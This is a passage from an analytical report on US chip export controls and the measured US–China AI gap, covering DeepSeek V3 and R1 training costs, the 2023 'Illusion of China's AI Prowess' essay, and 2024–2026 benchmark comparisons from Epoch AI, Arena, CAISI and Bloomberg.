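Some people expected the controls to strengthen the companies they were meant to restrain. When the bureau invited comments on its 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Another commenter said the rule had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. A third thought China could eventually produce the advanced chips it needed, though slowly and at great cost.

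The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that Chinese suppliers might get an opportunity, but replied that it had chosen items that Chinese firms needed and did not make themselves. It promised to watch for Chinese substitutes and adjust the rules. Kendler's testimony also lends the critics some support, since she reported that China was "surging resources" into its chip industry.

This forecast and the prediction of a widening gap can both be true, because they concern different companies and different periods. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but it hurts AI labs that would rather buy from Nvidia, at least until Huawei's chips are as good and as plentiful. The controls could therefore slow Chinese models for several years while helping to build a chip industry that eventually makes the controls ineffective. Whether that tradeoff favors the United States depends on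 how valuable the delay is, and people who expected AI to advance very quickly had reason to value it highly.

By the end of 2024 Raimondo sounded much less confident. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal (Ward and Fitch, *Raimondo*, 2024). She said the CHIPS Act, a $53 billion programme of support for American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls". Asia Times quotes her as calling the controls merely "speed bumps". But according to the Journal's article, as reposted on SemiWiki, she still considered it important to keep sensitive technology from China.

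Raimondo was about to leave office and had lobbied for the CHIPS Act, so she had a reason to play up its importance. Still, her admission is striking because she had been in charge of the controls. Calling them speed bumps implies that they slow China down, which fits Chilukuri's modest hopes for the policy but not her own aim, a year earlier, of stopping China from developing frontier models.

### What DeepSeek used to train V3

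A few days after Raimondo's interview, DeepSeek released V3, a model with performance close to that of leading American models. Its technical report, DeepSeek (2024), is unusually detailed about chips and costs, so V3 is the best-documented case for judging the controls.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until late October 2023. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 54 days with all 2,048 chips running. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for further training, for a total of 2.788 million.

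DeepSeek calculated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure became famous, but it covers only one successful training run, and a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that sum. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and the up-front cost of buying a cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its R1 reasoning models, and the figure doesn't include the cost of training that model.

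The reported number of GPU-hours is plausible, though some people doubted even that. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. To do that in the reported GPU-hours, each chip would have to average around 340 trillion operations a second, about a third of an H800's top speed for 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a separate estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. V3's low cost was consistent with the known relationship between compute and cost.

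The total is about ten times the training compute of GLM-130B, the best-trained model in Ding and Xiao's survey, and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed similarly or worse.

Most of that saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which Baidu's researchers had doubted in 2021. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on V3's hardware, puts training at 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama and 250 billion for V3.

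DeepSeek also found ways to cope with its chips' limitations. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid most of the delay from slow connections. The H800's slower interconnect should have lowered *u* in the formula for compute, but DeepSeek's engineers recovered much of the loss with software.

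### Whether the controls failed or took effect late

Many people saw V3 as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese lab had come close to the frontier with a small number of deliberately weakened chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop such progress, because better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute. If so, forecasters in 2023 overestimated how much a shortage of chips would limit Chinese labs.

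Defenders replied that the controls had taken effect late. The October 2022 rule allowed chips like DeepSeek's H800s, so V3 is not a test of the stricter rule that followed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in his own company. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs with far more chips could use them too.

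V3 shows that the controls failed to keep Chinese labs from building near-frontier models, which was Raimondo's aim in December 2023. China might still have done better without the controls, but nobody knows what DeepSeek could have built with 20,000 H100s.

The argument that the controls took effect late is hard to test unless its supporters say when the effect should appear, because they could otherwise keep postponing the predicted shortage. The H800s were ageing by 2025 and labs needed more and more compute to keep up, so it was reasonable to expect the effect in 2025 or 2026.

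### The balance of computing power in 2025 and 2026

Some Chinese labs were still relying on old chips. MiniMax, one of the start-ups that did well in the 2023 chatbot tests, released a reasoning model called M1 in June 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million. The United States had restricted sales of the H800 to China nearly twenty months before M1's release. M1 is evidence that the stock of older chips remained useful and that a shortage of newer ones had not stopped MiniMax from building new models.

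DeepSeek's 2,048 chips are a misleading guide to how many chips China has. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, alongside Google, Meta and xAI, among the companies with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest Chinese companies did not face the same shortage of compute as a start-up.

The United States still had much more computing power. In a dataset of known AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in spring 2025, US machines had about 75 percent of the total and Chinese machines about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had good reason not to disclose their machines, so the true Chinese share could be higher. Epoch AI also estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 150 times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

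It is unclear how much of this difference the controls caused. American companies also had more money to spend on data centres, and they led in computing power before October 2022. But the controls made it harder for rich Chinese companies to close the gap by buying more chips, and this part of the 2023 argument has held up best.

The controls then became less predictable. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant them. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with the H100's processing power and more memory, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold officials set in 2022. People who predicted in 2023 that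 chip controls would keep China behind had assumed, usually without saying so, that the United States would keep the controls in place.

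## "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess": from a lag to a case for regulation

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding combined the evidence about Chinese models, chips and censorship to argue that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Xiao and Ding had written the April survey. Toner worked at CSET and sat on the board of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Altman, had warned senators two weeks earlier that regulation might let China make faster progress.

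Schmidt had raised the same worry before Altman, claiming in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". People who share this worry believe that American rules would slow American labs and that Chinese labs would be free to take advantage. Toner, Xiao and Ding spent most of their essay arguing that Chinese labs were in no position to do so.

### The argument in steps

The essay's argument has roughly this structure:

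1. Chinese language models trail the best American ones by years.
2. Chinese labs advance largely by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. If research elsewhere slowed down, they would probably slow down too.
3. They rely on American chips, which Washington can restrict, and a weak economy is pushing Chinese start-ups overseas.
4. Censorship and AI rules already restrict Chinese developers far more than their American rivals.
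5. American rules might not slow American innovation at all, and without rules AI will do more and more harm.
6. Therefore, even if rules did slow American labs, China would not surge ahead, and fear of China is no reason to leave AI unregulated.

Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded only that China did not look ready to overtake the United States, not that the United States would keep its whole lead. They wrote that Chinese teams were often failing to keep up with the speed of research elsewhere, but they did not explicitly forecast a growing gap.

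"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" proposed that Congress make the main principles of two voluntary federal documents enforceable: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. It did not specify who would enforce the rules, what outside auditors would do, what companies would have to disclose or who would be liable when something went wrong, so readers could not tell how much the rules might slow anyone down.

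CSET's summary of the essay mentioned only the lag and China's reliance on American research and technology. Like Toner, Xiao and Ding, the AI governance newsletter Navigating AI Risks inferred from the American lead that there was room for regulation. In 2023 it reduced the question to how much regulation would slow innovation and how large the lead was. Its writers decided that the lead and the dangers of AI seemed large enough to justify guardrails, "even if it stifles innovation", but they gave no figure for the lead or the effect on innovation.

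### The evidence behind the premises

Toner, Xiao and Ding cited WuDao 2.0, the Ernie Bot launch and BAAI's plagiarised literature review as evidence of the lag. They added that users had found Ernie Bot mediocre at best and had seen it make mistakes in basic mathematics and translation. All three examples were embarrassing, but two came from the same lab. The essay does not mention GLM-130B, the best evidence in the survey that a Chinese lab could keep up. It also describes WuDao 2.0 as combining the predictions of several models, whereas the survey had described it as separate models for separate tasks.

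"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" took its evidence on chips from the survey, in which seventeen of the Chinese models had used Nvidia chips and only three had used Chinese ones. But the article acknowledged that Chinese labs could still legally rent the best American chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. So in June 2023, dependence on American hardware was more a weakness that Washington could exploit later than an obstacle Chinese labs already faced.

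The evidence on censorship was partly anecdotal. A Chinese chief executive had joked to Xiao that the country's language models were not allowed to count to ten because they would have to say eight and nine, which evoke the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Some users of XiaoIce, a chatbot that began at Microsoft, told the authors that it had become less capable, perhaps because of added restrictions. The essay also cited the January 2023 rules, which required companies to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and the April draft, which the CAC softened six weeks after the essay appeared.

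Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote only that the Chinese approach "could prove a real impediment", not that it already had. They also thought well-designed rules need not obstruct innovation, and warned that regulation was where the United States was most at risk of falling behind. This creates some tension in the essay, since China's rules appear both as a burden on its companies and as something the United States had yet to match. The two ideas are compatible only if the harm depends on how governments design the rules, and the essay contains little about which designs are harmless.

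### Four estimates of the lag

Ding and Xiao were involved in several descriptions of the lag that spring, and the descriptions sound quite different.

| Description | Who gave it | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far behind" | Ding and Xiao, April | The best Western models, in practice mostly GPT-3 | Parameter counts and benchmark scores |
| One and a half to two years | Ding, June | GPT-3 | Release dates of Chinese models with similar scores |
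| At least two or three years, perhaps more | Chinese researchers cited in the essay | The best American models | Personal judgement |
| "Years, not months" | Toner, Xiao and Ding, June | International competitors | The essay's evidence as a whole |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of measure. PanGu-α passed GPT-3 in parameters after 11 months, while GLM-130B matched its training compute after about 26 months, on the corrected figures. The lag behind GPT-3 could therefore be put at less than one year or more than two. Ding's estimate, which used benchmark results, falls between the two.

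The April survey and Ding's June interview may be consistent, because a person could reasonably describe a lag of 18 months as "not far behind." Ding's interviewer suggested that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than to five or ten, and Ding agreed before giving his own figure. Two years is a short lag compared with a decade, but it sounds much longer for a technology that had changed completely since the previous autumn.

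The Chinese researchers estimated a longer lag partly because they compared Chinese models with the best American ones, which by June meant GPT-4, rather than with GPT-3. GPT-3 was also three years old by then, so anyone who thought the best Chinese models were still only as good as GPT-3 would have put them three years behind, even though GLM-130B had matched it after just over two years. The extra ten months come from assuming that Chinese labs had made no progress since August 2022.

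That assumption was too pessimistic. MiniMax's July results on SuperCLUE suggest that the lag was already down to months for everyday conversation in Chinese, though longer for programming and hard reasoning.

The estimate may also be longer because the researchers were forecasting how long they would need to catch up, rather than estimating how far behind they were at the time. The essay does not make clear which they meant, who they were or how many there were. They probably knew their own labs better than any outsider, but their estimate was the essay's only number for its most important premise, and readers could not check it.

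Different yardsticks and targets can therefore explain most of the disagreement, but they do not justify how the essay resolved it. Ding had a measured lag of 18 to 24 months behind one old model. The essay omitted this figure, gave the longer, unmeasured one and summarised the lag as "years, not months". That wording barely fits 18 months, and most readers would have imagined a much safer lead.

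### The bomber gap and the concession

Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that Americans had a history of overestimating their competitors and should not let alarm about Chinese AI decide how they regulated the technology. They compared this alarm with two American mistakes of the Cold War. In the 1950s, officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Policy followed these estimates, but both gaps turned out to be fictional.

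The comparison suits the alarm of 2017 to 2021 fairly well. Allison and Schmidt had counted payment users and supercomputers much as earlier analysts had counted aircraft, and had concluded too much from the totals. But the comparison leaves out the times American intelligence analysts underestimated the Soviet Union. Most famously, they thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The Soviets were building something the United States had already shown to be possible, with the help of stolen designs, so their bomb is a closer parallel than a bomber fleet to a lab trying to reproduce GPT-4.

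A history of exaggerated threats is a reason to check alarming claims closely, but it is not evidence about the size of any particular gap. A senator in 2023 could not have used it to determine whether China was six months or three years behind.

Near its end, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" conceded that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner" and build a better record of innovation. It did not describe what that would look like or what the United States should do about its rules if it happened. The question was important because the article had called policymakers' position one "of strength", and a lead is a good reason to regulate only while it exists, whereas legislation usually lasts for years.

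### The slipstream

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that China's AI progress depended on American progress. They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, where there is less wind, and expected Chinese progress to slow if innovation slowed elsewhere. If so, an American slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than it seemed.

People still make this argument. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis from that September, which argued that tighter American rules could slow China too because China's advances were closely tied to the pace of US progress.

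The mechanism is plausible. Chinese labs can read American papers, adapt published models and train on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). They also learn which approaches are worth funding. If American labs produced fewer results, Chinese labs would have fewer to copy and would have to take more risks themselves.

How much American regulation would slow Chinese labs depends on the rule. A limit on very large training runs would give them fewer new results to copy, and "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" seems to address this case. A waiting period before release would delay anyone training on the new model's outputs, but the American lab could use the model for its own research in the meantime. Rules requiring companies to protect their models from theft could slow China more than the United States. A rule about how hospitals or employers use AI might slow American adoption while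 leaving Chinese labs with just as much to copy.

The slipstream also works with a delay. If American research slowed tomorrow, a lab 30 months behind would still have 30 months of American results to work through, while a lab six months behind would feel the effect within six months. The slipstream therefore offers the most protection when the lag is short, which fits awkwardly with the essay's first premise that the lag was long.

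Copying also helps explain why a follower might stay close, since reproducing a result usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. In actual races, cyclists often ride in a rival's slipstream to save energy and overtake near the finish.

The essay gives good evidence that Chinese labs had copied American work, but much less that they could not do original work if they had to. The dependence has also become less one-sided, since American labs can use the methods that DeepSeek published. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. An American slowdown would slow Chinese labs less as they do more original work.

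### How much of a lead would be left

A simple calculation can test the essay's conclusion. Toner, Xiao and Ding gave no figures for the effect of regulation, so the calculation is this reference's own.

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and rules slow its progress by a fraction *f* for *T* months. If the two sides would otherwise advance at the same speed and the follower keeps its full pace, the remaining lead is

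*L* − *fT*

If a 10 percent slowdown lasts three years (*f* = 0.1, *T* = 36), the leader makes 32.4 months of normal progress in 36 months and loses 3.6 months of its lead. A 30-month lead, in the middle of the range the Chinese researchers gave, falls to 26.4 months, and a six-month lead falls to 2.4 months.

If the slipstream makes the follower lose half as much pace as the leader, the leader's net loss is only 1.8 months. The last row of the table covers an extreme case in which the follower only copies and always takes the same time to do it. The follower keeps its full pace until it reaches the work American labs did after the rules began, then slows exactly as they did.

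| What the follower does | 30-month lead becomes | 6-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full pace | 26.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Loses half as much pace as the leader | 28.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Only copies, with a fixed delay | 27.0 months | 5.4 months |

All these figures are forward-looking lags, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. Backward-looking lags would be slightly longer, because a slower leader takes longer to make each improvement.

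The follower doesn't overtake the leader in any of these cases, so the essay's conclusion holds even with a short lead. But a short lead leaves much less margin for error. If the follower kept its full pace, rules would have to slow a leader with a 30-month lead by 83 percent for the follower to catch up in three years. With a six-month lead, 17 percent would be enough. If rules slowed the leader by 10 percent indefinitely, a 30-month lead would last 25 years and a six-month lead would last five.

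The short lead turned out to be closer to the truth. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Policymakers who believed the essay in 2023 could be careless about the burden of rules, but with a lead of about seven months they needed a rough estimate of *f*.

### How much safety rules might cost

Alexander tried to estimate this in 2025 for two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and for a federal proposal. These mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report serious problems. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that did similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company might spend $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a future $25 billion model.

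People who worked in AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised the estimate to 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for possible later demands, such as outside audits and technology to track where chips are. He thought that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China and that these rules would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times.

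Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, a 2 percent rise in costs would shorten the lead by only three to six days. That loss would also happen only once, whereas the steady slowdown in the formula reduces the lead further every month.

Alexander supports AI safety rules, and the estimate depends heavily on a few informal conversations and his own guesses. Even if it is several times too low, the true figure would be only a few weeks. The more serious limitation is that it covers a narrow set of rules. He thought that laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions, could do much more damage by discouraging small companies from using AI. A pause in training would cause an even longer delay, because *f* would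 be 100 percent. A six-month pause would eliminate a six-month lead unless Chinese labs slowed down too.

The effect of delays before release is easier to estimate in months. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before their release, after abandoning a 90-day version. If every leading company took part and the wait delayed nothing else, the lead in models available to customers would shrink from six months to five under the signed order, and to three under the earlier version. The lead in research might not shrink at all, because companies could keep working on their next models during testing.

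Rules could also speed up progress over a longer period. Navigating AI Risks gave the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where weak enforcement of safety rules contributed to the disaster and the public backlash badly hurt Japan's nuclear industry. If a modest rule prevents an accident that would have led to much harsher rules, the true value of *f* could be negative. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can estimate the size of this effect in advance.

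### Which premises need a long lead

The claim that policymakers could act from a position of strength needs a long lead, because it implies they can regulate without knowing how much the rules would slow American labs. With a 30-month lead, the rules could slow those labs by 80 percent, rather than the 10 percent in the calculation, and China still would not catch up within three years. With a six-month lead, a 20 percent slowdown would be enough for China to catch up in that time. The essay's modest conclusion, that China would not surge ahead, can hold even with a short lead if the rules slow American labs only slightly or if Chinese labs slow down considerably when American labs do.

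The argument about China's heavier rules does not depend on the length of the lead, but it is weaker than it looks. Any rules in force in China were already affecting how fast its labs progressed, so they could help explain the existing lag but could not offset a new slowdown in the United States. Only additional Chinese restrictions could do that. The April draft was a serious candidate in June 2023, but the softer final version reduced the expected effect.

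China's later progress also makes it hard to argue that heavy rules must hold a country back. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, pointed out that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. Some companies gave up on generative AI because of the rules. But he thought that talent, capital and computing power mattered much more than regulation, and that Chinese officials had limited the damage by writing narrow rules and revising them often.

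This contradicts the essay's expectation that rules would be a serious obstacle for Chinese labs, yet it supports the essay's advice. If China could catch up under rules far heavier than those discussed in Washington, moderate American rules are unlikely to be disastrous. Sheehan added that regulation had not caused China's success. A lab that copies proven methods may also cope with heavy paperwork better than one that has to experiment, so China's experience as a follower does not show how much the same rules would hinder the leader.

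China's dependence on American chips is the premise least weakened by a short American lead. A country can be only months behind in models and still have far fewer chips to train the next ones. Alexander based his version of the argument on the American advantage in chips, so it did not require a lag of several years. But that advantage depends on export policy. He cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large chip sales to China would cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. If that became the overall ratio, the American lead would shrink by roughly eight to 17 months under his conversion of computing power into time, compared with a few days for the safety rules.

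How much a lead matters depends on whether being first brings a permanent advantage. In a 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Toner accepted that the United States and China were competing but doubted that they were in a race, because a race has a finish line and only the first to cross it wins. If AI that can improve itself gives its first owner a permanent advantage, losing 3.6 months could be decisive. If AI instead keeps improving and spreading through the economy without giving anyone such an advantage, a country could lose a few months, or even fall behind for a while, and recover. Regulating with a short lead would be much safer in the second case, which the 2023 essay did not discuss.

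Toner also thought the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. A successful theft would immediately erase any lead in models, whether six months or 30, though China would still need enough chips to make full use of them. She said the best hope was that China might not bother, since many people now believed the gap between the best closed and open models was small.

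## How large the gap proved to be, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to score higher on Epoch AI's combined measure came out 14 months later, in May 2024. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* appeared about 11 months before that Chinese model, when GPT-4 was the best American model.

American labs had released better models than GPT-4 by May 2024, so Chinese labs had not caught up with them just by passing GPT-4. Several organisations have since tried to measure the remaining gap. Their results for 2026 range from about one to eight months, mostly because they measured different things.

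### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As scaling01 explains, the index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *c*, the benchmark's difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

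predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A computer then searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all known results. This makes it possible to compare models from 2023 and 2026 that never took the same test, provided other models took both tests.

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows daily until a Chinese lab improves on the best Chinese score, and then it drops. It has averaged seven months since 2023, but it reached 14 months just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

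The scores are also uncertain. The original GPT-4's estimated score is 125.8, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 118.6 to 130.4. Epoch AI found that the American frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the range covers about ten months of progress. The date when China passed GPT-4 could easily be off by several months. The index also doesn't measure price or speed, and it covers only models that outsiders can test.

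### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model, in December 2024. Its March 2025 update scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 134.1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had updated in October 2024.

R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025, was the bigger surprise. OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. R1 scored 139.3, which beat the four-month-old o1-mini (136.6) and came close to the month-old o1 (142.7).

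DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores them against fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this method needs neither labelled examples nor a second model to judge the answers.

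Ding and Xiao's survey included nothing like InstructGPT, which suggested in 2023 that Chinese labs might be slow to adopt new training techniques. But a Chinese lab had a competitive reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first, even though OpenAI had not published its method.

Investors reacted to R1's cost more than to its rank. Major American technology companies temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value, because cheaper training could reduce demand for the chips and data centres they were selling or building. The drop reflected investors' surprise, as the fall in Baidu's shares had in 2023, and did not show that China had taken the lead.

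### What the Arena votes show

Stanford's comparison relies on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated *D* points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of their contests, excluding ties.

Fortune (2026) reported that at the start of Stanford's series, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the ratings.

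| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead in points | Contests the American model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (1,322) | ChatGLM-6B (under 1,000) | over 322 | over 86% |
| February 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) | 39 | 56% |

The first row exaggerates how far behind China was, because Arena could rank only the models it had access to, and in May 2023 those did not include China's best. ChatGLM-6B had 6 billion parameters, and its developers had already built a model more than 20 times as large. Baidu had not yet opened Ernie Bot to the public.

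Stanford HAI described the March 2026 gap as 2.7 percent and concluded that it had "effectively closed". The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the American model would win just as often. The 56 percent in the table is more informative and shows a small but real preference among users.

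Votes are also a weak test of difficult work, since voters may miss subtle errors in a proof or a program. According to research cited by Stanford HAI, companies could test several versions of a model before choosing which to list, and training on Arena-style data raises a model's rating. Chinese and American companies could both use these methods, which makes the ratings less reliable but doesn't clearly favour either country.

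### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was then the most capable Chinese model but still trailed the leading American ones.

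The most detailed comparison concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and, like Epoch AI, combined them with item response theory. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point lead that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

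The two models' results were much closer in some fields than in others.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve school competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
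| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench used questions that CAISI or its partners had kept from the public. DeepSeek had left both tests, and the hacking challenges, out of its own report. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained its model for well-known tests or had chosen flattering ones to publish. The public mathematics tests are also so easy that they hardly distinguish between current models.

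CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out the most obvious way to bias the comparison. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test. The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. It suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

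These findings are compatible. If the leader speeds up and the follower copies it with a fixed delay, the gap in points grows while the lag in months stays the same. CAISI itself wrote that American models tended to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was also more favourable to China. It found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42 percent on PortBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

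Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar trend in hacking skills, using 70 narrow tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its conclusion that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Bloomberg's percentages

Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, produced the figures that newspapers repeated most often in 2026. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the estimate fell to about 3 percent.

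The October figure comes from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the higher score.

A small percentage gap can hide a larger difference in ability when both scores are high. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so the Chinese model lost about 14 percent more points. A three percent gap could also represent either two weeks or six months of American progress, depending on how quickly American scores were rising near the top of the scale.

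The best score also does not describe the whole field. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who wrote the report, warned that such rankings keep changing and that Chinese companies could struggle to make money whatever their rank. The series is good evidence that Chinese models improved quickly on this benchmark during 2026, but not that the United States was only 3 percent ahead in AI.

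### Kimi K3 and the wider field

By 2026 China's progress no longer depended on DeepSeek. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. The phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan each had one. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips.

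Because of this breadth, one company's failure affects the lag less. In 2023 a bad launch by Baidu could affect opinion of Chinese AI as a whole. From June to September 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a model that observers considered the best Chinese model yet.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of the parts of a website that users see. It also finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8.

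scaling01 examined the claim the next day and found it much too strong. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems that Epoch AI ran, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

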